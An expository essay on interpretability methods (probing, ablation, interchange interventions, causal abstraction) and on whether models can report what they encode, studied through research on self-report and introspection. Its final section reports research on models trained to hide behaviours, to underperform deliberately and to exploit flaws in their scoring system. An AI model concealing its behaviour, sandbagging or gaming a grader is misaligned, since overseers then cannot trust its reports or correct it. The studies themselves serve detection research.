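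## Testing whether the network uses what it encodes

A probe can perfectly read information that has no effect on a network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network that adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its hidden layer has three units: the first computes *i* + *j*, the second *i* + *j* + *k*, and the third just *k*. The output copies the second unit, because the weights from the other two are zero.

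A probe can read *i* + *j* from the first unit and *k* from the third without error. But someone can set both units to any values and the output will still be the correct sum. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the third and then combines them.

The same paper reports a similar result in a trained network. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right on 88.5 per cent of a difficult test set. One useful step in this task is to work out how the objects of the two sentences relate, for instance "bread" and "stale bread". Probes could detect this relation at nearly every position the researchers tried, and measuring the probes' selectivity led to much the same conclusion. But when the researchers altered the activations at these positions, they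 found that only a few held the relation in a way that affected the answer.

### Removing or repairing information

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, Harding removes it from an activation and checks whether the network does its task less well. She judges how much of the information remains by how uncertain a probe becomes, measured as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 0 bits when the probe is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two labels. If a probe for sex drops from 95 per cent confidence to 60, its entropy rises from about 0.29 bits to 0.97. Harding calls a change of this kind an ablate intervention if it meets two further conditions.

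First, the change must make every plausible readout less certain, because the network's later layers may read the information differently from any one probe. Second, the change must leave other properties alone. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose we remove the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. This may be because BERT used that information, or because the same change scrambled what the activation encoded about the structure of the sentence. To rule out the second explanation, we can train probes for the other properties and check that their predictions barely change.

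Nobody can check every other property, so researchers also compare the result with a random change of the same size. Suppose the network that detects diabetic eye disease, which also encodes sex, is right 90 per cent of the time. If removing the directions that encode sex lowers its accuracy to 84 per cent, and removing the same number of random directions lowers it to 89, the network probably uses something in the first set. If both lower it to 84, the experiment provides no evidence that sex matters.

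A common way to remove a property is to train a linear probe, delete the directions it uses, and repeat on what is left until no linear probe can recover the property. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still recover it afterwards, and that the procedure can delete parts of other properties encoded in overlapping directions. The procedure therefore gives only coarse evidence of whether the network uses the property.

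The correct intervention tests for errors, such as whether BERT rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" because it took "waltzes" for a verb. We change the activation until probes read "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then becomes more inclined to accept the sentence, the activation had misrepresented the word. If not, the cause of the error lies elsewhere. One can make the change by small steps that reduce the probe's error:

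*h* ← *h* − α∇*L*(*h*)

Here *L* is the probe's loss for the true label, ∇*L* is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step.

### Copying a state from one input to another

In an interchange intervention, which requires no probe, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and saves part of its activation. The experimenter then runs the network on a different input, the base, with the saved part copied in. A hypothesis about how the network works predicts what the output should now be.

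One test of the adding network uses (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. If the first unit held a running total that the network used, copying its value from the source run into the base run would replace 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and change the output from 6 to 12. The output stays at 6.

A task called hierarchical equality illustrates how the method works on a trained network. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. Psychologists use versions of this task to test whether children and animals can recognise a relation between relations. One way to solve it is to decide whether the objects in each pair match, then compare the two results.

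Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". The experimenter then replaces the state for the second pair with the one from a source input, (D, E, F, F). If the network uses that state as the algorithm would, it now has two matching pairs and should answer "true". This is a good test because the source's answer is also "false", so accidentally copying that answer would not produce "true".

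However, the swap can't show whether the state holds the relation between the third and fourth objects or just the objects themselves. A network that stored the two objects and compared them only later would also answer "true", because it would now be working with A, A, F and F. To distinguish these cases, one has to try to split the state into parts and copy each part separately.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

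Causal abstraction makes the comparison between a network and an algorithm precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the central condition as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

*L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm. The map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates each intervention *i* on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The condition requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result give the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

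Trained networks rarely meet the condition perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then looks for places in the network that could hold its variables.

These places need not be single units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that answers "true" only if its two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both 1. One unit holds 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and the other 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*, and the network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying *p* from the source into the base should make the answer "true",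 but copying the first unit gives a sum of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, because that unit mixes *p* and *q*. If we rotate the pair of values by 20 degrees, the first coordinate holds *p* and the second holds *q*. Copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, and the network answers "true".

In a layer with many units, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method in the 2023 paper, finds one by training. An algorithm adjusts the rotation to make the outputs after swaps match the predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter has to choose how many dimensions each variable occupies, but a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too.

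The researchers applied the search to a network with three hidden layers that solved hierarchical equality perfectly. They tried three algorithms, all of which give the right answers. These are the accuracies for 16 units per layer and the largest subspaces they tried at that size:

| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each pair, then compare the results | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
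| Compare the first pair, then do the rest in one step | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Store the first object, then do the rest in one step | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Chance accuracy is about 0.50. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because each is the best of three searches and was measured on the swaps used to train the rotation. Still, the contrast in the first layer is large. For the algorithm in the top row, a search over groups of whole units reached only 0.60, so the researchers would have missed the structure without rotation.

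Geiger and colleagues then tried to split the state for the first pair's relation into parts that held the two objects. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the network had encoded "same" or "different" and not just the objects. A similar experiment on BERT had the opposite result. BERT's task depended on whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "vehicle". A subspace in the ninth layer gave an accuracy of 1.00 for this relation, but it split almost perfectly into one part for each word (0.98), so it encoded the two words and not the relation between them. Likewise, a subspace that acts as though it holds a patient's sex might hold several separate measurements of the eye.

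### When the intervention itself misleads

Training fits a network's weights to the activations it normally produces, but an intervention can produce quite different ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why this is common in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If a network's natural activations have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius *r*, copying the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) into (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, about 1.4*r* from its centre. Grant and colleagues found that three widely used methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, shifted activations away from their natural range.

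Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by weights *W*, and the unnatural part *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* and nothing downstream changes. Other shifts produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small network that separates class A from class B, with a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. They added the average difference between the classes to the activations for class B, which is a standard way to turn one class into the other. The answer changed to A, but for one of the two inputs in class B it changed only because the inactive unit became active.

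An experimenter who checked only the answer would have counted this as a success. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps.

A search for subspaces is especially prone to this problem because it selects directions for changing the output. According to Grant and colleagues, Makelov and others showed in 2023 that such a search can combine information the network ignores with a dormant pathway, one that affects the output but does not vary between natural inputs. Suppose one unit is +1 for women and −1 for men, and no later layer reads it. A second unit is 0 for everyone, but would push the answer towards "female" if it became positive. If we copy a woman's state into a man's along the direction halfway between the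 two units, the man's state changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second unit becomes active, and the answer changes to "female". The swap appears to show that the network uses the record of sex in the first unit, even though that unit never affects the answer.

Comparing the new state with natural ones would give reason to doubt the result, since no photograph produces anything like (0, 1). Grant and colleagues build this comparison into the search with a penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values for the algorithm's variables. In a language model with seven billion weights, the penalty kept altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. On artificial data, it also helped subspaces found on one set of classes work on another. They caution that staying closer to natural activations lowers the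 risk of using hidden pathways but does not remove it.

Interventions can also fail to detect information that the network uses. Harding raises the possibility of backup mechanisms, which take over when a component fails. If two parts of a network carry the same information and either is enough for the right answer, removing one won't change the answer, even if the network normally relies on it. One remedy is to remove both, but this requires knowing where the second one is. Harding suggests looking at how an intervention changes the prediction that can be read from each later layer, not just the final output, because an effect may be visible before the backup compensates for it.

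### When the mapping is too flexible

The outcome of an interchange test also depends on how freely the experimenter may redescribe the activations before copying part of them. The adding network can pass the test it failed if its hidden layer is redescribed. Suppose the experimenter describes the layer by the first unit, the difference between the second and first units, and the third unit. This description is (3, 3, 3) for the input (1, 2, 3) and (9, 6, 6) for the input (4, 5, 6). Copying the first number of the second description into the first description gives (9, 3, 3). Converting back to the original units makes the second unit 9 + 3 = 12, and the output is also 12.

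The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so by this test the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, even though its first unit has no effect on anything. Looking for unnatural activations would not help, because the altered state is exactly the one that (4, 5, 3) produces. A rotation cannot produce this result, but the redescription that produces it is linear and very simple.

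Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit for hierarchical equality with the same design. One gate compares the first pair but has no influence on the output, and another gate computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs. The circuit can be suitably redescribed as the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. They acknowledge the strong intuition that the circuit does not really work that way.

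*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result. If the experimenter may use any reversible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between real inputs. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Intuitively, if every activation identifies its input, an unrestricted map can make each combination of base and source produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

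Such a map might exist but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps. With these maps, the comparison of pairs appeared in all three layers of a network trained on hierarchical equality, including the later layers, where it had seemed to be lost. The maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

The next test used language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm was to identify the order of the names and use it to choose one. Flexible maps matched this algorithm to models with random weights 100 per cent of the time. With a model of 410 million weights, the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to master the task after about 3,000 steps. But the accuracy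 of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own and approached 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. An experimenter who allows only linear maps may miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, but one who allows very flexible maps can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between. Flexible probes raise the same difficulty.

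Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm in a thin sense, but they deny that all such claims are explanatory. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases, which a contrived map will probably fail to do. They cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two others might be given the same question in Turkish lira.

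This reply is reasonable but requires a more demanding test than usual. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they had not used to train the maps, and maps for random networks still passed. The new cases therefore have to differ in kind from the training examples, as a change of currency does. Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that reversible networks could not learn the necessary maps. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, where accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but not for the other algorithms.

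For now, linear maps are the better choice, because they distinguished the trained language model from the untrained one and flexible maps did not. But even a linear map can make a network appear to take a step it does not take, as the adding network shows. Experimenters should therefore also report how well the same search does on a network with random weights, and whether simpler interventions on the original units give the same result.

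### What the state is wrong about

The correct intervention assumes that an activation can be wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops this requirement. In this account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it. These conditions are jointly sufficient, but Yetman leaves open whether they are all necessary.

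Harding included misrepresentation because it is supposed to explain failure, as correct representation explains success. Yetman replies that someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well if they drive only on highways. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on how accurate the representation is.

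The argument is sound, but it does not show that representations can do without a standard of correctness. The highway map is wrong about the other streets, and the example works only if we can say so. Yetman's point is a stronger objection to Harding's method of detecting errors, which checks whether correcting a state improves performance.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two places in the city, and it would be odd to credit the owner with a separate representation for each journey.

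We can test both accounts on a simple network. Suppose that men usually have longer retinal vessels than women, and that 80 per cent of people fit this pattern. (These facts are invented.) A network trained on sex labels comes to rely entirely on vessel length. One internal state registers "long" or "short", and later layers turn "long" into "male" and "short" into "female". Here is what happens with photographs of three men:

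| Vessels in the eye | State registers | Answer | After correcting the state for length | After correcting the state for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | "Female" (wrong) | Still wrong | Right |
| Long, but partly hidden by blur | Short | "Female" (wrong) | Right | Right |
| Short, with a scratch that resembles a vessel | Long | "Male" (right) | Wrong | Still right |

The man with partly hidden vessels is the easier case, because the state is wrong whether it represents sex or vessel length. The case of the man whose short vessels the network registers correctly is harder. Changing the state to the one typical of men corrects the answer, so by Harding's test the state misrepresented his sex. But a correct intervention must leave other properties alone, and this one makes the state wrong about the length of his vessels. Harding anticipates such cases and allows that, if two properties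 go together so closely that no intervention can separate them, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the state represents.

The scratched photograph supports Yetman's complaint about tasks. The network mismeasured the length of the vessels, but correcting the measurement makes its answer worse. Harding's test does not count the mismeasurement as an error because the test detects only errors that harm performance on the task at hand.

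Yetman's conditions allow the state to represent both vessel length and sex, because it carries information about both and the network's answers depend on it. For the man with short vessels, the state would be right about length and wrong about sex. But whether it represents sex depends on whether the network's behaviour towards sex is robust, and Yetman gives no threshold for that. If the link between vessel length and sex held in one country but not in another, it would be unclear whether the state represented sex. Yetman's objection to task-relative representation favours length as the content. If engineers reused the same state to predict a disease that affects vessel length, length would help to explain the network's success at both tasks, while sex would help to explain only its success at the first.

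Interchange interventions also suggest that the network uses vessel length rather than sex. When the state from one person's photograph is copied into another's, the answer always follows the length that the network registered for the source. Leaving aside blurs and scratches, the algorithm "measure the vessels, then answer" has an interchange accuracy of 1.00. The algorithm "determine the sex, then answer" has an accuracy of 0.80, because one source in five does not fit the pattern linking vessel length to sex.

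Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that one can always describe a network by an algorithm that includes its mistakes, and on that description no internal state is ever wrong. To say that a state misrepresents something, we must prefer an algorithm that fits the network less well, so we need a reason other than accuracy. They suggest two possible reasons. The less accurate algorithm may be simpler, or some larger system may treat the network's departures from it as errors and tend to correct them.

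Neither reason gives much support for treating sex as the content in this example. Determining sex is no simpler than measuring vessels. Training corrected wrong answers about sex, but nothing corrected them after training ended. Sex can still be the content on an account such as Shea's, which is based on the task that training stabilised. But vessel length is the better description for predicting what the network will do with new photographs. On that description, the network still gave the man with short vessels a wrong answer about his sex, although the state that led to it correctly represented his vessel length.

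## Testing whether the network can report the distinction or use it in other tasks

A network that learns a distinction in one task may be unable to use it in any other. The philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described this in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), contrasting knowledge in a system with knowledge available to the rest of the system. Karmiloff-Smith had asked children to draw a house that does not exist. Children of four to six mostly changed the size or shape of the parts, or left some out. Children of eight to ten also moved parts around and added parts from other things, such as wings. She concluded that the younger children had a routine for drawing houses that ran from start to finish, and that children later recode such routines in a form that other processes can take apart and recombine.

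Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that this recoding comes after a child has mastered the task. They thought the neural networks of the time lacked it, because nothing in their training drove further change once they succeeded. This contrast between children and networks suggests two tests. A transfer test checks whether a system can use a distinction in a task other than the one that taught it. A report test asks the system to state the distinction. A system could pass the transfer test and fail the report test, since on Karmiloff-Smith's account knowledge becomes available to other processes before a child can put it into words.

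Neither test can be run on the retinal network alone, because it has no "rest of the system" that its knowledge could be available to. Engineers could train a new final layer on its activations for another task, but that layer would in effect be a probe, and the engineers would have supplied the part that uses the information. A better transfer test connects the image network to a second system with its own abilities.

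### Joining an image network to a language model

In a vision-language model, an image network called the encoder processes the picture, a small connecting network converts the encoder's activations into inputs for a language model, and the language model answers questions. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) joined four encoders to the same language model without changing the encoders' weights. They then compared the language model's answers with what they could read from each encoder directly.

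The six tasks required looking rather than background knowledge. In one, a dot marks part of an object, such as an animal's left leg, and the model has to say which of four dots in a second picture marks the same part of another object. To read an answer from the encoder, the researchers compared its activation at the first dot with its activations at the other four and chose the most similar. They also gave the language model a blank picture, to see how well it would do by guessing. These are the percentages of correct answers with DINOv2, the encoder that did best on five of the six tasks:

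| Task | Read from the encoder | Model's answer | Answer with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of different objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match points in two photographs of one scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Say which object is nearer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Match art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

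The same readout still worked on activations from the connecting network and from most layers of the language model, so the information was still present there. Training a better prompt helped only slightly. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned each part of the system separately, with the same number of adjustable weights, tuning the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks. They conclude that the language model fails to use information that is easily accessible to it.

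The comparison favours the encoder because the readout for matching tasks receives the positions of the dots and a rule for comparing them, while the language model has to find the dots and work out what to do with them. Some of the gap therefore reflects this extra work.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, made a fairer comparison in newer models by training a probe on the activation that produces the model's answer. In one task, the second picture contains exact copies of four squiggles from the first, in new positions, and the model has to find the copy of a marked squiggle. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41 per cent of the time and the probe 64 per cent. Correcting for the model's preferences among the four answer letters reduced the gap to 21 points. But when Zhang removed or amplified the directions the probe used, the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so its answers did not seem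 to depend on them.

Photographs gave different results. On matching points between two views of a scene, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77 per cent and the probe at the answer position scored 80. On matching parts of different objects, they scored 44 and 43 per cent, so the probe did no better than the model's own answers. But a readout from the part of the language model that holds the picture scored 16 points higher than this probe, so the information had entered the language model without reaching the answer position. Zhang then trained only a few attention heads, the components that let one part of the input draw on another. This changed 0.02 per cent of the weights and raised accuracy on the task by 25 to 28 points.

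The gap has therefore narrowed on some tasks but has not closed. The older models that Fu and colleagues tested on pictures from the same collection were near chance at matching points between views of a scene. The remaining failures often concern relations. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL recognises basic visual attributes in diagrams but struggles with the direction of arrows and with multi-step paths. In *CueClash* (2026), information about a scene's layout reached the language model in two versions of Qwen3-VL, but the smaller version drew maps whose ratio of depth to width was only a quarter of the true ratio.

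Models can also ignore a picture almost entirely. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) identifies 83 pictures that had almost no influence on Qwen3-VL's answers, though probes on the encoders of six models still scored between 72 and 79 per cent on them. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) improved the accuracy of several families of models without any training, by masking the picture to highlight the regions that the models' deeper layers attended to. These studies used models with public weights. The strongest commercial models are closed, so outside researchers can test their answers but cannot check whether their activations contain information missing from those answers.

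### Rules that a model follows but cannot state

Researchers can also give a language model a report test. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) introduced an early one, ArticulateRules, in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* Each input is a string of five words or numbers, and a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", determines whether its label is "True" or "False". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified inputs with over 90 per cent accuracy under ten kinds of rule, including on inputs they had altered to detect whether the model was using a slightly different rule, for instance by changing "receive" to "recieve".

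When asked to state the rule in its own words, this model was right in none of 200 cases. Given a choice between the correct rule and a wrong one, it beat chance on only about half of the ten kinds. After further training on correct explanations, its score for stating the rule in its own words was still zero for seven of the ten kinds.

GPT-4 did much better without fine-tuning. It had to learn each rule from labelled examples in the prompt. On the three kinds of rule it classified best, it stated the rule correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-3 in the same test. Sherburn and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4's advantage to its training in following instructions, which their version of GPT-3 had not received. GPT-3's failure may therefore reflect its general ability to explain as much as the rules it had learned.

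A correct statement of the rule is not conclusive here either, because GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from the examples in the prompt even if it used a different procedure to classify.

### Reporting preferences learned from choices

To prevent a model from reading the answer off the examples, an experimenter can teach the distinction by fine-tuning and ask about it in a fresh conversation. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute received a random weight ω between −100 and 100, and Macbeth prefers whichever flat has the larger total

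ω₁*x*₁ + ω₂*x*₂ + … + ω₅*x*₅

where *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the flat's attributes on a common scale. The models trained on 50 choices for each character and never saw the weights.

The researchers used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in its learned weights, so they were informative but far from precise. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01).

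Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report correctly for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for preferences that the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation found for people in comparable studies is about 0.80.

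Later models can thus report distinctions much finer than the rules GPT-3 failed to state, at least when asked directly, but they may still leave these distinctions out of their explanations. Plunkett and colleagues cite several studies in which models' written reasoning omitted factors that had influenced the answer. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites work by Balasubramanian and others, who found that vision-language models mention influential cues even less often when the cues are in a picture than in text.

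### Faithful reports and grounded reports

A person can correctly report why they made a choice without drawing on how they made it. Someone who has just chosen a flat may say that quiet mattered to them, but base this only on the fact that it matters to most people. The report is still correct if quiet did influence the choice. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report faithful if it matches the behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produces the behaviour. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both.

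They repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of language models whose weights are public, so they could examine the models' internals. They left the original weights unchanged and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, only on choices. A typical prompt asked the model to imagine being Prometheus, choose between two hotels that differed in distance from the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age, and answer with a single letter. A separate prompt asked for five numbers from −100 to 100, one for each attribute, without the choice itself.

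Decision performance is the correlation between the preferences the researchers had invented and those the model's choices revealed. Faithfulness is the correlation between the preferences its choices revealed and those it reported. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model, with 32 billion weights, had a decision performance of 0.82 but a faithfulness of only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, decision performance was 0.92 and faithfulness was 0.83. The model had become able to report its preferences although nothing in its training rewarded reports.

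Clark and Karmiloff-Smith described the same order in children, who first master a task and later can use that knowledge more widely, though a pre-trained language model already has the words and tends to answer questions. However, the reports of models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights never became faithful, although these models learned the choices about as well. Those with 4 and 8 billion weights ended with negative faithfulness, meaning that their reports tended to be the opposite of their behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues cannot yet explain this.

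To find out what had changed in the largest model, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's contributions from its 64 layers, one layer at a time, starting from either end. The effects on choices and reports appeared five or six layers earlier in the faithful version than in the unfaithful one, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers during training. They propose that the model already had some mechanism for putting such information into words, but that it could use the preferences only if they were available early enough.

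One test of the idea restricted where a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, could store its preferences. When training could change all 40 layers, the model's reports were not faithful. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful and its choices remained good. When training could change only later layers, faithfulness was about zero or negative. Faithfulness therefore depends on which layers training can change, not just on how many weights it can adjust.

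These experiments examine when reports become faithful. To test whether the reports are grounded, Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of the network that matter for choosing with those that matter for reporting. They trained more small adapters, each for one new character, on top of both the unfaithful and the faithful versions of the largest model. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the faithful version reported well.

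For each adapter, they estimated how much each component contributed to the model's choices and to its reports by gradually turning the whole adapter up from zero and tracking each component's effect. The similarity between the two sets of contributions is 1 if the components matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if the proportions are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices also peaked there in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

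Because these contributions are only estimates, the researchers also kept the weight matrices that contributed most to one task, switched off the rest of the adapter, and tested the model on the other task. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of their full effect. This is good evidence that choices and reports depend on more of the same matrices in the faithful models.

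The similarity scores are weaker evidence about any particular report, because they varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If both groups followed normal curves, a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than one from the other group only about 82 per cent of the time. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives true reports through an unrelated process.

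The design also makes it hard to separate faithfulness from the amount of training, because every faithful model in the comparison was built on the longer-trained version. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in a further analysis by checking, within the unfaithful version alone, whether characters with more similar contributions also had more faithful reports. The correlation was 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.38, so the relationship is in the expected direction but may be very weak.

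The preferences were also simple by design, each a weighted sum of five attributes. In Gemma 4, another family of models, only the version with 31 billion weights gave strongly faithful reports. It did so without the long delay, and a faithful adapter again stored the preferences in early layers. The researchers give no comparison of choosing and reporting for that family.

### When a true report is a stored fact

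*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states beyond what the input reveals (privileged access). It must also come from second-order computation, meaning that some state in the model represents another of its states. Accuracy alone cannot establish the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. This rule might detect interventions reliably without meeting the second condition.

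They regard the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, and accept that it deals well with privileged access. But they object that fine-tuning may have given the model a stored fact about its preferences. The model would then retrieve this fact when asked, without monitoring how it makes any decision. Plunkett and colleagues had acknowledged a similar possibility and did not claim to have shown introspection.

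The later work on Qwen3 partly answers this objection. The components used for choosing and for reporting overlapped much more in the faithful models than in the unfaithful ones. If training on Prometheus's choices had left one record that drives the choices and a separate record that Prometheus dislikes noise, the reports would still be true, but the two tasks would depend on different components. The results also fit, however, with a single record that the model uses both to choose a hotel and to answer questions about noise. A report from that record would be grounded, because it shares a cause with the choice, but it would describe a standing preference, not how the model made a particular decision. The report might not even be about the model, since the preference belongs to Prometheus.

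A single record that serves two purposes is enough to show that a distinction is available to the rest of the system. Showing that a model observes its own processing takes more, and the evidence that Singh and colleagues collected is mostly negative. In one type of experiment, models learn to predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple probes could predict these labels about as well from the input words alone, so the models' success did not require privileged access to their activations.

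Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected "thought". They included trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept, for instance by telling it that it was obsessed with sushi. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 11 per cent of the trials with a real injection and 49 per cent of the trials with only the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B did better when it could answer only "injection" or "nothing", but was near chance at telling the two kinds of manipulation apart when it had a separate answer for each. These models seem to respond to something unusual, whatever its source. Models trained to tell the difference might do better, though success would not settle whether the second condition is met.

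### When a model does not report a distinction

Models can also fail to report behaviour that they are known to have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3, each with a known behaviour, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context. They trained a single adapter that made all these versions describe their own behaviour, then applied it to models it had not been trained on, including 56 that other researchers had given a hidden behaviour and trained not to admit it. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. Two of the behaviours, which never came up under direct questioning without the adapter, appeared in 22 and 26 per cent of answers with it.

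A very small change was often enough to improve the reports. In Qwen3-14B, the simplest type of adapter on a single layer achieved 69 per cent of the full adapter's performance, and adding one fixed vector to one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the models already had. Their evidence supports this, but an introspection adapter is much like a probe that outputs sentences, and some of what it produces comes from its own training. Deliberate underperformance was mentioned in 33 per cent of answers from two models that did it and 16 per cent of answers from comparable models that did not, a d′ of only about 0.6.

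The adapter's reports could also be correct but incomplete. One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in the system used to score its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned their shared aim. Models that complied with harmful requests written in code reported complying but did not mention the code.

A network's failure to report a distinction is therefore weak evidence that it does not encode or use it. Qwen3-32B's choices already followed the invented preferences closely when its reports hardly matched them. The model may hold the information in layers that its reporting mechanism cannot use, or it may have learned not to disclose it. It may also need different conditions to report accurately. When Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning first, its reports stayed fairly faithful throughout training.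 The model also reasoned before making its choices in this test, so the choices may have changed too. Similarly, expert chick sexers can sort chicks without being able to explain fully how they do it.

If a model does not report a distinction, this shows at most that the distinction was not available, under the conditions of the test, to whatever produces the model's statements about itself. Even that conclusion requires evidence that the model can report something comparable. GPT-3's failure to state its rules is hard to interpret because it was bad at stating rules in general. The result for Qwen3-14B is more informative because the model could report its preferences when training had put them in early layers. Its failure to report them after training on all the layers is therefore more likely to be due to where or how it stored them than to an inability to describe preferences.

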